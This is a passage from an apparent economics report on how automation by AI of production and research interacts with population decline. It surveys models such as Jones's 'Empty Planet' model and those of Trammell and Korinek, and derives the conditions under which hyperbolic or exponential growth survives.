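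Boikos and colleagues think a weaker effect is more realistic, and connect it to research on class sizes. Fewer children mean smaller classes, and studies find that pupils learn slightly more in them. In this version they assume human capital per person grows by 0.534% a year, its average in the United States over the previous 70 years. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, total human capital shrinks by 0.466% a year, and technology levels off much as it does in Jones's model. With β = 3 and λ = 1, the ceiling is about 2.2 times today's level. Income per person still grows by 0.534% a year forever, because better-educated people also produce more goods with the same technology. If the population shrank by less than 0.534% a year, technology would keep improving too.

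Human capital would therefore have to keep growing forever at a rate measured during a long expansion of schooling. If an extra year of school makes a worker 10% more productive, sustaining this rate would require people to spend one more year in school every 18 years. After two centuries, they would be studying for 11 years longer than they do now. Human capital could delay the Empty Planet by a long time, especially in countries where few people now go to university, but it is hard to see how it could prevent it.

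Another group of models explains why education rises as births fall. The correlation between population growth and productivity growth was once positive but turned negative during the 20th century. In *The Past and Future of Knowledge-based Growth*, Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz (2012) explain the change by arguing that parents trade the number of children against the schooling of each. When parents choose smaller families, the next generation is smaller but better educated, and productivity can grow faster even though population growth has slowed. Strulik's *Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline* (2024) extends the argument, with human capital instead of headcount as the input to research.

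This mechanism probably did help to sustain growth through the demographic transition, but it is much weaker evidence about the very long run. *R&D-based Growth in the Post-modern Era*, which relies on the same trade-off, claims only that medium-run prospects are better than standard theory implies. *Demographic change and R&D-based economic growth* replaces the immortal households of standard models with overlapping generations, and finds that slower population growth can go with faster economic growth during a substantial part of the transition.

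The trade-off between having more children and educating them better does not guarantee lasting growth either. Yi and Zhou (2025), in *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth*, combine this trade-off with research that responds to incentives. Their economy passes through four phases, which they call Malthusian, prosperous, aging and stagnating. As in Jones's model, parents overlook the benefit their children bring to everyone else. Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2024), in *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects*, find that slower population growth can raise or lower long-run growth in income per person, depending on whether the benefit of smaller classes exceeds a critical level.

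### Knowledge that becomes obsolete

In Jones's main model, no ideas are lost as the population shrinks, so living standards stop rising but do not fall. He notes that living standards would fall if knowledge depreciated at a constant rate. A civilisation with libraries and computers is less likely to forget what it knows than the Tasmanians were, but knowledge can also lose its economic value without being forgotten, as typewriter repair skills did.

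*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of obsolescence in a model with capital, labour and knowledge. People save a fixed fraction of output, as in Solow's model, and part of the saving pays for research. In the long run, the growth rate of output is a constant, ψ (psi), times the growth rate of population. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, output shrinks by ψ% a year, so income per person rises if ψ is below one and falls if it is above one.

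In their baseline ψ is 0.95, so a population decline of 1% a year would raise income per person by about 0.05% a year. Le Van and colleagues describe such outcomes as technological progress making up for demographic decline, but in their baseline the stock of knowledge is shrinking by 0.65% a year. Income per person rises because the exponents on capital and labour add up to only 0.9. Doubling all the machines and workers then less than doubles output, so having fewer people raises income per person. This contradicts the usual argument that adding a second, identical factory doubles output, unless something like land is scarce. When the two exponents add up to one, ψ is 1.10, and the same population decline lowers income per person by about 0.1% a year.

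The model has a case in which knowledge grows while the population shrinks. This requires existing knowledge to help enough in finding more, both directly and by raising the output that funds research, that β falls below about 0.06 with the other baseline values unchanged. The baseline value of β is 1.2, and Jones's values are 2 and 3. Le Van and colleagues also prove that this growth path is unstable, so an economy that starts slightly off it will generally move further away.

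## Growth models in which AI replaces labour

In most models of a shrinking population, people do all the research, and growth ends because they can do only a finite amount of it. If AI can replace people, machines could make goods, do research or both, with different effects on growth. Trammell and Korinek analyse these cases separately in their 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*. They keep the number of workers constant in most cases, which separates the effect of automation from that of population decline.

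### Machines that build machines

Suppose that machines can do everything people do in production. The two are then perfect substitutes, and output is the sum of what each produces:

Y = A K + B N

Here A is the productivity of machines and B the productivity of people. Machines are part of output, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines eventually grows at

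g_K = sA − δ

This growth rate doesn't depend on population size. Growth is exponential even if technology never improves again, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Investment alone sustains growth, unlike in Solow's model, because machines here can produce without workers.

If A grows at rate g_A, output eventually grows at g_A + sA − δ. Because sA grows exponentially, output grows double-exponentially. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. They also expect A to rise faster than it does now, because firms today gain most from inventions that make scarce workers more productive, but once machines can work alone, improving the machines becomes profitable.

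Double-exponential growth can be slow for decades. If machines produce a third of their own value each year, a quarter of output is invested, 5% of machines wear out each year and A rises by 1% a year, growth starts at 4.3% and takes 70 years to reach 13%. If machines instead produce their whole value each year, growth starts at 21%. How fast an automated economy grows in its first decades therefore depends mainly on how quickly a machine produces output equal to its own value.

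Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate this for AI workers. In their model, production needs both workers and ordinary capital, but an economy can add workers by buying computers. They use a common estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and at their hardware prices a computer that powerful costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, investing 20% of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year without any technological progress. The result depends heavily on the cost of a worker. If it were ten times as high, growth would fall to 6%, before subtracting depreciation. The $15,000 also covers only computation and electricity, and an AI that did the work of a builder or a nurse would need a body as well.

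Machines don't have to be cheap to replace people, however. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that can turn capital either into ordinary equipment or into robots that do everything a worker does. Robots become worth building once one costs less than

(1−α)/α × K/N

Erdil and Besiroglu put United States capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, which gives about $424,000 of capital per worker. With α = 1/3, a robot would be profitable at any price below about $850,000. This threshold rises with capital per worker, so economic growth would eventually make such robots profitable even if their price never fell. This assumes that somebody can build a machine that does all the work of a person, at whatever cost.

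Growth may speed up even if machines replace people only in making other machines. If consumer goods still need people and have a Cobb-Douglas production function, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. With α = 1/3 and capital growing by 21% a year, consumption grows by 7% a year, and labour keeps a constant share of income in that sector. But if people and machines are gross complements in making consumer goods, consumption can grow only as fast as workers become more productive, so accumulating machines would not make people much better off.

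The effect on wages is less clear than the effect on output. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding more machines leaves wages unchanged. Wages rise if machines are good but imperfect substitutes, because having more of them makes human work somewhat more valuable. Wages can also fall if robots become so productive that firms build robots instead of equipping workers. In each case nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of machines, so average income per person can grow very fast while people who live on wages gain little.

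### Why people would keep saving

Investment pays for all of this growth, so growth would stop if people stopped saving. They might have a reason to, since anyone who expects to be a hundred times richer in 20 years has little need to put money aside. Economists describe the choice with an equation for the growth rate of consumption:

g_C = (r − ρ)/σ

where r is the interest rate and ρ (rho) measures impatience. The last parameter, σ (sigma), measures how strongly people prefer to have similar consumption from year to year. If it is high, they want to enjoy some of their future wealth now.

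Anyone can invest in machines, so the interest rate must equal the net return on machines, A − δ. With ρ = 2% and σ = 2, people choose consumption growth of 4% a year if that return is 10%, 9% if it is 20% and 19% if it is 40%. If A rises exponentially, the growth rate of consumption eventually does too. Output cannot lag behind consumption forever, so it must also grow double-exponentially. The saving rate may fall along the way, but if σ is above one, it approaches 1/σ, which is half of output when σ = 2 and a tenth when σ = 10. Falling saving would stop the acceleration only if σ rose without limit, and quickly enough, as people got richer.

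This argument is about people who plan far ahead and own the machines. Automation also moves income from workers to the owners of machines. At present, people who live mainly from capital save more than people who live from wages, so automation would probably raise saving. But saving can fall if most machines belong to retired people who are spending their wealth.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the period when workers' savings still pay for part of the investment in automation. Automation reduces the wages that those savings come from, so automating too early destroys part of the funding for further automation. The economy reaches what they call breakaway when the savings of those who own machines and artificial workers can pay for all further automation. Automating more tasks can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers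 total output slightly, because it moves income towards owners. Edhan and Hellman fix the saving rate for each kind of income, which rules out the response to interest rates that Trammell and Korinek's argument depends on. The two results are still compatible, because a shortage of savings could delay the start of machine-driven growth but is unlikely to stop that growth once wages are a small part of income.

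### What land does to the acceleration

An economy of machines still needs land, energy and minerals, which Trammell and Korinek treat as a single fixed input. With T for land and θ for its share of income, as in Kremer's model, and with machines doing all the work,

Y = A K^(1−θ) T^θ

In the long run capital grows as fast as output. Since land doesn't grow, this gives

g_Y = g_A + (1−θ) g_Y, so g_Y = g_A/θ

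Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. At exactly 5%, output grows at g_A/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times the growth rate of technology. The same calculation for today's economy, with a capital share of one third, gives 1.5 times. If technology improves by 1% a year, automating production therefore raises growth from 1.5% to 20%. This growth is exponential because each extra machine has slightly less land to work with. As the share of natural resources gets smaller, the growth rate rises without limit.

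Output growth may take a very long time to reach 20% a year. If machines produce a third of their value each year, and saving and depreciation rates are the same as before, growth starts at 4.2% and takes about 80 years to reach 10%. Growth would be 20% from the start if machines produced their whole value each year.

The other doubt is whether land's share, which has been steady in recent decades, would stay at 5%. Trammell and Korinek point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rises in step with output, an economy growing by 2% a year would take centuries to reach that rate, but one growing by 20% a year would reach it in less than 50 years. If machines and natural resources are gross complements, land's share then rises towards 100% and growth from machines alone ends. Land's small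 share today is good evidence that resources would not stop a boom at the start, but weak evidence about whether they would limit an economy thousands of times larger.

### Research by machines, production by people

Now suppose the reverse, that machines can do research but production still needs people. Extra machines can't make up for a shortage of workers, so output grows roughly in proportion to A N, and the stock of capital grows with output. With capital in place of researchers, the ideas production function becomes

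g_A = c K^λ A^(−β), which is proportional to A^(λ−β) N^λ

With a constant workforce, ε is again λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic only if λ is greater than β.

For the American economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of λ/β of about 1/3, which is far below the threshold. At that value, automating research helps little. If β = 3, λ = 1 and technology starts out growing at 1% a year, then after 100 years it reaches 1.73 times its starting level with automated research, compared with 1.59 times with a constant number of human researchers.

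If population grows by n a year, growth in technology settles where the falling term A^(λ−β) exactly offsets the rising term N^λ:

g_A = λn/(β − λ)

With human researchers, the steady growth rate would be λn/β. If λ/β = 1/3, automating research raises it from n/3 to n/2, or from 0.33% to 0.5% when the population grows at 1%. Lasting growth still depends entirely on population growth, because production needs people and pays for the machines that do research.

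This calculation is for the very long run, and growth could be much faster in the decades before then. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years. With λ/β = 1/3, a one-off hundredfold increase in the number of researchers that the same amount of capital supports would eventually make technology ten times better than it would otherwise have been. This increase would not itself change the long-run growth rate, but some of those researchers could work on machines that replace people in production, which could change it permanently.

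### Why machines might get better returns from research

The value of 1/3 comes from research by people, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why machines might do better. More money for human research pays for more people, who can communicate only slowly by talking and writing, whereas more money for AI can pay for one larger system whose parts exchange information very quickly. Doubling the resources may then waste less effort on duplication, which would raise λ, possibly above one.

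Larger systems might also lower β. Many inventions combine existing ideas, but a person can keep only a few in mind at once. As knowledge grows, people also have to study for longer before they can add to it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, think that AI could largely escape this burden because it can absorb much more of what is already known. But they think ideas also get harder to find because people make the easy discoveries first, and better researchers wouldn't change that.

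AI labs can also copy their best researcher. As the research workforce has grown, the average ability of researchers has probably declined, which makes the returns to research look worse than they are. One estimate that corrects for this puts λ/β at about 3/5. This is still below the threshold of one, but at that value automated research would raise steady growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth.

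Returns to research also seem to be much better in computing than elsewhere. The efficiency of chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working on them, which implies λ/β of about 5 if progress in other industries hasn't contributed to chip design. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek infer a value above one. Returns this high would easily lead to hyperbolic growth if research needed only better chips and software, but the economy also needs progress in fields such as medicine and construction, where returns may be closer to the average.

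*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this gap by separating an AI system's narrow ability to improve algorithms from its broad ability to do economically useful work. Only the narrow ability feeds back into further improvement in algorithms. AI could therefore get better at improving AI at an accelerating rate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

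Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration can stall. Suppose an AI system uses half its computation on each of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes infinitely efficient, the system still needs half as much computation as before, so its efficiency only doubles. They call this a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

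### Limits on the pace of research

Some research may have to wait for results from the real world. A firm learns to make a product well partly by making it and seeing what goes wrong. If research needs this kind of information as well as intelligence, even a very large number of brilliant AI researchers will eventually run short of it. The scarce input to research would then grow with output instead of with computing power. Trammell and Korinek observe that AI has advanced by using the huge amount of text and images on the internet, and may now need records of what people learn on the job.

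A different problem is that experiments take time, and some cannot start before others finish. In the extreme case, the growth rate of technology rises with the number of researchers but can never exceed some maximum. Automating research then only brings the growth rate closer to that maximum. Philip Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, finds this fairly plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If machines also take over production, growth under such a limit is double-exponential at best. The limit might rise as technology improves, for example because better instruments make experiments quicker. Hyperbolic growth could depend on how much it would rise, which nobody knows.

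This kind of model belongs to a rival school of growth theory, which holds that research on any one product yields steady improvement forever, but that a larger population develops more products and spreads its researchers across them. The school uses this, rather than ideas getting harder to find, to explain the past century's slowdown in research productivity. Trammell found that nearly all such models imply, absurdly, that output could become infinite in almost no time if society quickly cut the number of products and concentrated its researchers on the rest. The exception is the model in which adding researchers to a product brings sharply diminishing returns. Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the slowdown. But because many growth theorists believe the rival account, he thinks forecasts of explosive growth rely too heavily on the semi-endogenous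 model.

Falling profits from invention may also limit growth. An inventor profits from a new product only until someone invents a better one, a process economists call creative destruction, so each invention is worth less when inventions arrive faster. In an example by Aghion and colleagues, machines first discover a new general technology, and people then invent a product that uses it. As AI makes the discovery instantaneous, each product is replaced sooner and earns less profit. People leave research for ordinary jobs, inventing each product takes longer and longer, and growth falls towards zero.

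Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this result disappears if AI can also do the second step, and that it assumes AI research costs nothing. If the research costs money, firms stop paying for it once nobody is turning its discoveries into products. A government could also pay for research that no longer makes a profit. So although creative destruction is a good reason to doubt that partly automated research speeds up growth, it gives little reason to doubt that fully automated research can.

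### Machines in both sectors

The feedback loop is strongest when machines can do both production and research. Let ξ (xi) be the exponent on capital in research, which takes the place of λ when machines do only part of the work. With a constant population,

Y is proportional to A K^α, and g_A is proportional to K^ξ A^(−β)

If capital stays proportional to output, the first equation gives K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the second gives

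g_A proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

The exponent on the right is ε, so growth is hyperbolic if

ξ/(1−α) > β

The shortcut used here isn't exact, because capital falls behind output when growth accelerates, but a full proof gives the same condition. The result goes back to Aghion and colleagues, whose original proof contained an error that Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced when Jones gave it the problem.

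In the proof, the condition comes from a feedback loop between technology and capital. A 1% improvement in technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again, until capital is 1/(1−α)% higher. More capital speeds up research, and each 1% increase in capital eventually raises technology by ξ/β%. If the product of these two numbers is above one, each round of the loop produces a larger gain than the last. Wear removes only a fixed percentage of machines each year, so it can delay the singularity but not prevent it.

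In this model, α and ξ increase with the share of tasks that machines do. At today's α of 1/3, with β = 3 and machines doing all research, so that ξ = λ = 1, the gain is 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, and growth slows. Growth becomes hyperbolic once α passes 2/3. Erdil and Besiroglu use a slightly different estimate of research returns and find almost the same threshold, an exponent of 0.68 on machines and AI workers in production. If machines do half the research and ξ is 0.5, α has to pass 5/6. A singularity can therefore occur while people still do a substantial part of the work, as long as production is Cobb-Douglas.

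When machines can do all production, α reaches one if land is unlimited. The gain is then infinite, and growth is hyperbolic for any β, as long as capital contributes something to research. With land in the model, the exponent on capital is 1 − θ, and the condition becomes

ξ > θβ

This is the condition for hyperbolic population growth in Kremer's model, with machines in place of people. At θ = 5% and β = 3, ξ only has to exceed 0.15. The land constraint is therefore far too weak to prevent hyperbolic growth when machines do research as well as produce goods, although it reduces double-exponential growth to exponential growth when they only produce goods.

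If natural resources and machines are gross complements, the resource share rises as machines accumulate, and the condition eventually fails. With β = 3 and fully automated research, this happens when the share passes one third. Growth then slows unless research improves resource efficiency fast enough. The share is less than 5% today, so even this pessimistic case allows a substantial period of acceleration. Trammell and Korinek add that if only finitely many technologies can be discovered, β must eventually rise without limit and growth must end.

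### Automating one task at a time

The Cobb-Douglas case probably overstates the power of partial automation, because in it abundant automated work can always make up, at least in part, for a lack of human work. Aghion and colleagues consider it more natural to assume that tasks are gross complements.

In their task model, output requires a large number of equally important tasks. Machines do a fraction f of them and people do the rest. Each automated task gets K/f machines and each human task N/(1−f) people, and one machine does as much as one person. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, output is

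Y = 1 / [f²/K + (1−f)²/N]

If machines are so plentiful that the first term disappears, output reaches a ceiling of N/(1−f)². This ceiling is 4N when machines do half the tasks, 100N when they do 90% and 10,000N when they do 99%. It quadruples each time the number of human tasks halves.

Automation in this model therefore works like a technology that makes workers more productive. Machines take over some tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Capital becomes less productive in a sense, because the same machines are spread over more tasks. Automating another task raises output only if there are more machines per automated task than people per human task.

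If firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by 2% a year. Growth can then stay exponential forever, with f approaching one but never reaching it. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as the share of tasks they do falls towards zero. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on things that still need human work, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. The model can therefore explain why two centuries of automation did not make growth explode.

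Likewise, automating a constant percentage of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. If 1% of the remaining tasks in both production and research are automated each year, with β = 3 and λ = 1, technology improves by 0.67% a year and output per person grows by about 2.7%, with no population growth. This requires the number of machines in research to keep growing, and output would grow too slowly to pay for them if production still depended on people as much as before.

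When machines take over the last task, the second term in the equation disappears. Output is then proportional to K, and the number of people no longer affects it. But growth can accelerate well before that point if tasks become automatable faster than machines are built to do them. At f = 99%, it makes sense to leave all the automatable tasks to machines only once there are 99 machines per worker. Until then, some people do work that machines could do, and an extra machine adds as much to output as an extra person, so growth proceeds as if machines could do everything. Starting from one machine per worker, with the number of machines growing by 20% a year, this phase would last about 25 years and end with output at 100N. After that, the tasks that still need people increasingly limit output.

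So the last 1% of tasks affects whether growth can accelerate forever, but growth can be very fast for a generation regardless. How long the fast phase lasts depends on the remaining tasks, some of which might stay difficult even for machines. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, which have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. When tasks are complements, slow progress in the essential ones eventually limits growth, whether people or machines do them.

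People might also invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, as they long have. Trammell and Korinek reply that every new task draws on the same finite set of human abilities, so machines that have all of these abilities can do the new tasks too. The exceptions are services in which customers specifically want a person, such as childcare, sport or religious services. Economic theory cannot predict how much people will spend on these.

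The task models so far take the pace of automation as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes it depend on data, which allow machines to take over more tasks. More output provides more data and capital, which in turn raise output. Data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they produce a singularity, even if machines and people are complements at any given level of automation. This result requires that machines can learn the remaining human tasks from data. Any tasks they cannot learn this way remain weak links.

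All these models also measure output as the quantity of a single good, whereas actual growth includes new products. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that once models include new goods, economists can infer little from theory alone about how full automation would affect measured growth. Hyperbolic growth in A or Y may therefore not appear hyperbolic in official statistics.

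The table lists the main cases for a constant population. "Slowing" means that technology keeps improving, but at a rate that falls towards zero.

| What machines do | Further assumptions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology fixed, land unlimited | Exponential, at sA − δ |
| All production | Technology improves steadily, land unlimited | Double-exponential |
| All production | Technology improves steadily, land share of 5% | Exponential, at 20 g_A |
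| All research | λ < β | Slowing |
| All research | λ = β | Exponential |
| All research | λ > β | Hyperbolic |
| All research | Fixed speed limit on research | Exponential, up to the limit |
| Part of research | Creative destruction discourages human researchers | Faster or slower than before |
| Part of both | Cobb-Douglas, ξ/(1−α) < β | Slowing |
| Part of both | Cobb-Douglas, ξ/(1−α) > β | Hyperbolic |
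| A constant share of the remaining tasks in both each year | Tasks are gross complements | Exponential |
| All of both | Fixed speed limit on research, land unlimited | Double-exponential |
| All of both | Land share below λ/β | Hyperbolic |
| All of both | Resources and machines are gross complements, λ < β | Accelerating at first, then slowing |

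## When explosive growth survives a shrinking population

Economists have mostly studied population decline and automation separately. Jones's formula for a shrinking population does not include machines, and most automation models keep the number of workers constant. Combining the two shows when automated research can still produce hyperbolic growth while the population falls. The starting equations come from the published models, but the combined formula and the numbers derived from it are new to this report.

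### Automated research in a shrinking economy

Suppose that machines do a share f of research and people do the rest, with a Cobb-Douglas function combining them:

g_A = c × [K^f N^(1−f)]^λ × A^(−β)

Production still needs people, so total output grows roughly in proportion to A N. If capital tracks output, A N can take the place of K, and

g_A is proportional to A^(fλ−β) N^λ

Automation changes the exponent on technology (A) but not the exponent on population (N). A smaller population has fewer researchers and produces less output to fund research machines, so halving the population halves research input, whatever share of research is automated. Automation adds feedback because better technology raises output, which funds more research.

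This is the equation that Jones solved, with β − fλ in place of β. Writing ε for fλ − β, his solution becomes

A/A0 = [1 − (ε g0/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(−1/ε)

If ε is negative, technology levels off as before. If ε is positive, technology reaches infinity when the square bracket reaches zero. The factor (1 − e^(−ληt)) never quite reaches one, so this happens only if

ε g0 > λη

and the date of the singularity is

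t = −(1/(λη)) × ln(1 − λη/(ε g0))

Feedback from better technology raises technology's growth rate, g_A, by a proportion ε g_A each year, while population decline lowers it by a proportion λη. If the feedback is stronger when automation begins, growth speeds up, which strengthens the feedback further. If it is weaker, growth slows and the feedback fades. A singularity therefore requires technology to be improving faster than λη/ε when automation begins, whereas with a constant population any positive ε is enough, however slowly technology improves at first.

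With λ = 1, f = 1 and β = 0.5, ε is 0.5 and the threshold is twice the rate of population decline. The table gives the time until the singularity, or what happens if there isn't one.

| Yearly population decline | Technology starts growing at 1% | At 2% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 100 years | 20 years |
| 0.25% | 277 years | 115 years | 21 years |
| 0.5% | Growth stays at 1% | 139 years | 21 years |
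| 0.75% | Ceiling of 9 times the start | 185 years | 22 years |
| 1% | Ceiling of 4 times the start | Growth stays at 2% | 22 years |

The size of the initial boost from AI matters more than the exact rate of population decline. If automation leaves the growth rate at 1%, a population decline of 0.75% a year prevents the singularity. If automation quickly raises growth to 10%, even a decline of 1% a year delays the singularity by only about two years, because the population shrinks little in that time.

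Partial automation makes the condition harder to meet. With the same λ and β, if machines do three quarters of research, ε is 0.25 and the threshold doubles to four times the rate of decline. If they do half or less, ε is zero or negative and no starting growth rate is high enough.

Assuming that capital tracks output makes the dates somewhat too early, because capital falls behind when output accelerates. The assumption affects the threshold less, because growth is constant there and capital can keep up. If production is Cobb-Douglas, better technology also increases the number of machines used in production, so fλ/(1−α) replaces fλ in the formula for ε. With α = 1/3, this makes the feedback from automated research 50% stronger.

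But a β of 0.5 is very optimistic for the economy as a whole. With β = 3 and λ = 1, automating all research still leaves ε at −2. If technology grows by 1% a year at first and the population shrinks by 1% a year, automation raises the ceiling only from 1.6 to 1.7 times today's level. If automation also lifts the initial growth rate to 10%, the ceiling is 4.6 times today's level. Living standards would then rise a lot but still stagnate eventually.

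The gain could be larger if machine researchers multiplied much faster than output for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models such a case, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Once AI's research effort matches that of humans, the number of effective researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade. Technology reaches about 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, which would take more than 300 years at the normal pace. Losing 1% of human researchers a year would hardly matter during such a boom. But β is still above λ, so technology jumps to a higher level without a singularity. Once machine researchers can multiply only as fast as output, the survival condition applies again.

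The same paper considers a case in which experiments must be done one after another, so the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grew fivefold each year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of about ten million. With ten million researchers at the start, that increase would only double the growth rate.

### Total output and output per person

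When the population shrinks, output per person can rise while total output falls. In the example with a ceiling of nine, where the population shrinks by 0.75% a year, total output peaks after 92 years. By then technology is 2.25 times its starting level, but the population has halved, so total output is only 12.5% higher than at the start. After that, output per person keeps rising towards nine times its starting level while total output falls towards zero.

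Automating production changes this more than automating research does, because labour is then no longer necessary for output. Sasaki (2022), in *Growth with Automation Capital and Declining Population*, studies an economy in which robots, P, are perfect substitutes for workers:

Y = K^α (N + P)^(1−α)

Technology is fixed. People save a fraction s of output and invest it in robots or in ordinary capital, whichever pays more. With enough saving, total output eventually grows at

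sR − δ, where R = α^α (1−α)^(1−α)

As in the simpler model of machines that build machines, population size does not appear in this growth rate. Output per person grows faster, at sR − δ + η, because fewer people share the output each year.

For Japan, Sasaki uses a population decline of 0.19% a year, a capital share of 0.3 and depreciation of 7%. If households save 10% of output, about their actual rate, income per person stops growing in the long run. If they save 15%, it grows by 1.3% a year. Income per person grows only if saving exceeds 12.5%, and total output grows only if saving exceeds 12.9%, so between those rates income per person rises while total output falls.

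These thresholds depend on the cost of a robot, which the model assumes, so they are not a forecast for Japan. If a robot that does one worker's job cost half as much, saving 10% would be enough for per-person growth of about 2% a year.

However, automation may change how much people save. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers saving, so the capital stock shrinks and output falls. Sasaki's model excludes this possibility because its saving rate is fixed.

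If machines also do all the research, population disappears from the equation for technology as well. Growth is then hyperbolic under the same condition as with a constant population, and a 1% population decline does not delay the singularity. The survival condition therefore applies only while production or research still requires people. If both are fully automated, total output could accelerate even as the population shrinks.

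### Automating tasks faster than people disappear

Machines may take over work one task at a time, with the remaining tasks still requiring people. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, with an elasticity of substitution of one half and plentiful machines, output approaches a ceiling of N/(1−f)². If firms automate a fraction a of the remaining human tasks each year, this ceiling grows by

2a − η

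a year. The ceiling on output per person grows by 2a whatever happens to the population. Total output can grow in the long run only if 2a is greater than η, so a 1% population decline requires firms to automate at least 0.5% of the remaining tasks each year. If tasks are such strict complements that none can replace any other, the requirement approaches 1%.

The same race takes place in research. If machines take over research tasks at the same pace, effective research input also grows by 2a − η a year, and technology can keep improving at

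g_A = λ(2a − η)/β

With a and η both at 1%, λ = 1 and β = 3, technology improves by 0.33% a year. Automation in production adds 2%, so output per person grows by about 2.3% a year and total output by 1.3%. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it avoids the Empty Planet result as long as automation continues at this pace. If 2a falls below η, research input shrinks and technology again approaches a ceiling.

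Benjamin Jones, who developed the task model with Aghion and Charles Jones, considers gradual automation more likely than a machine that copies a whole human researcher. In a webinar published as GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, he pointed out that each automated task gives the remaining researchers more leverage, and thought this might be enough to overcome the problem of population decline without a singularity.

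The requirement is modest compared with how thoroughly machines have taken over farming and calculation, but it must be met indefinitely. Automating 0.5% of the remaining tasks each year halves the human share every 140 years, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. If f stops at 99%, automation stops raising output per person, and total output shrinks with the population unless technology improves fast enough.

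### A sceptical set of models

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, study AI and population decline together and conclude that a growth explosion is "not imminent". In all three of their models, AI assists human researchers without replacing them.

In one model, AI helps researchers rule out dead ends, which raises λ. If the population grows, the growth rate of technology rises without limit. If the population is constant, growth can settle at a steady rate, and if the population shrinks, growth collapses. AI in this model affects only how far the economy is from explosion or collapse.

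Another model has two kinds of technology, general technology A_L and AI technology A_I, and progress in each makes researchers in the other field more productive:

g_L = (A_I R)^0.8 × A_L^(−3.1)

g_I = (A_L R)^0.8 × A_I^(−0.4)

R is the number of researchers, which in the long run grows or shrinks with the population. The exponents 3.1 and 0.4 are the values of β that Almeida and colleagues take from estimates for the American economy and for semiconductors, respectively. If the population grows by 1% a year, general technology eventually grows by 1.6% and AI technology by 5.2%. If it shrinks by 1%, they report growth rates of −1.6% and −5.2%.

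Their remaining model lets AI help people find and combine existing knowledge, so the β of general technology falls as the ratio of AI technology to general technology rises. They calculate, using projections of American population growth to 2100, that the long-run growth rate of both kinds of technology falls from nearly 15% a year to nearly −3%.

The negative growth rates are a mistake. The right side of each equation is a product of positive numbers, so technology can never shrink. Almeida and colleagues look for a constant growth rate that satisfies their equations, but with a falling population the only such rate is negative, and the economy can never reach it. Both growth rates instead fall towards zero, eventually by 0.8% of their value each year, and technology levels off. In their year-by-year simulation, general technology is still growing by 2.6% at the end of the century and AI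 technology by 9%, although their long-run formula gives negative rates for that date.

Correcting this makes the outcome less dramatic but doesn't change their main point. With these parameters, AI that only makes human researchers more productive cannot keep technology growing as the population disappears, so the outcome is still Jones's Empty Planet result.

The paper's conclusion that growth won't explode is less robust. As long as both βs are positive, growth in the model with two kinds of technology can explode only if the product of the βs is less than the product of the λs. With the paper's figures, the βs multiply to 1.24 (3.1 × 0.4) and the λs to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), so there is no explosion. But if λ/β for AI technology is about 5, as estimated for chip research, then with λ = 0.8 its β is 0.16 instead of 0.4. The product of the βs falls to 0.50, and growth can explode.

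A shrinking population would still make explosive growth harder to achieve. With a β of 0.16 and a population decline of 1% a year, growth accelerates once general technology is improving by more than 5.3% a year and AI technology by more than 22%. It can also accelerate if one improves more slowly than this but the other improves much faster.

Almeida and colleagues present two cases in which growth explodes while the population shrinks by 1% a year. In one, progress in AI makes further progress in AI easier (β = −0.4). In the other, this is true of general technology as well. The thresholds in the first case are only about 0.2% a year for general technology and 1.7% for AI. Almeida and colleagues consider such parameter values unlikely, so they disagree with more optimistic economists partly about whether AI research gets harder or easier as AI improves.

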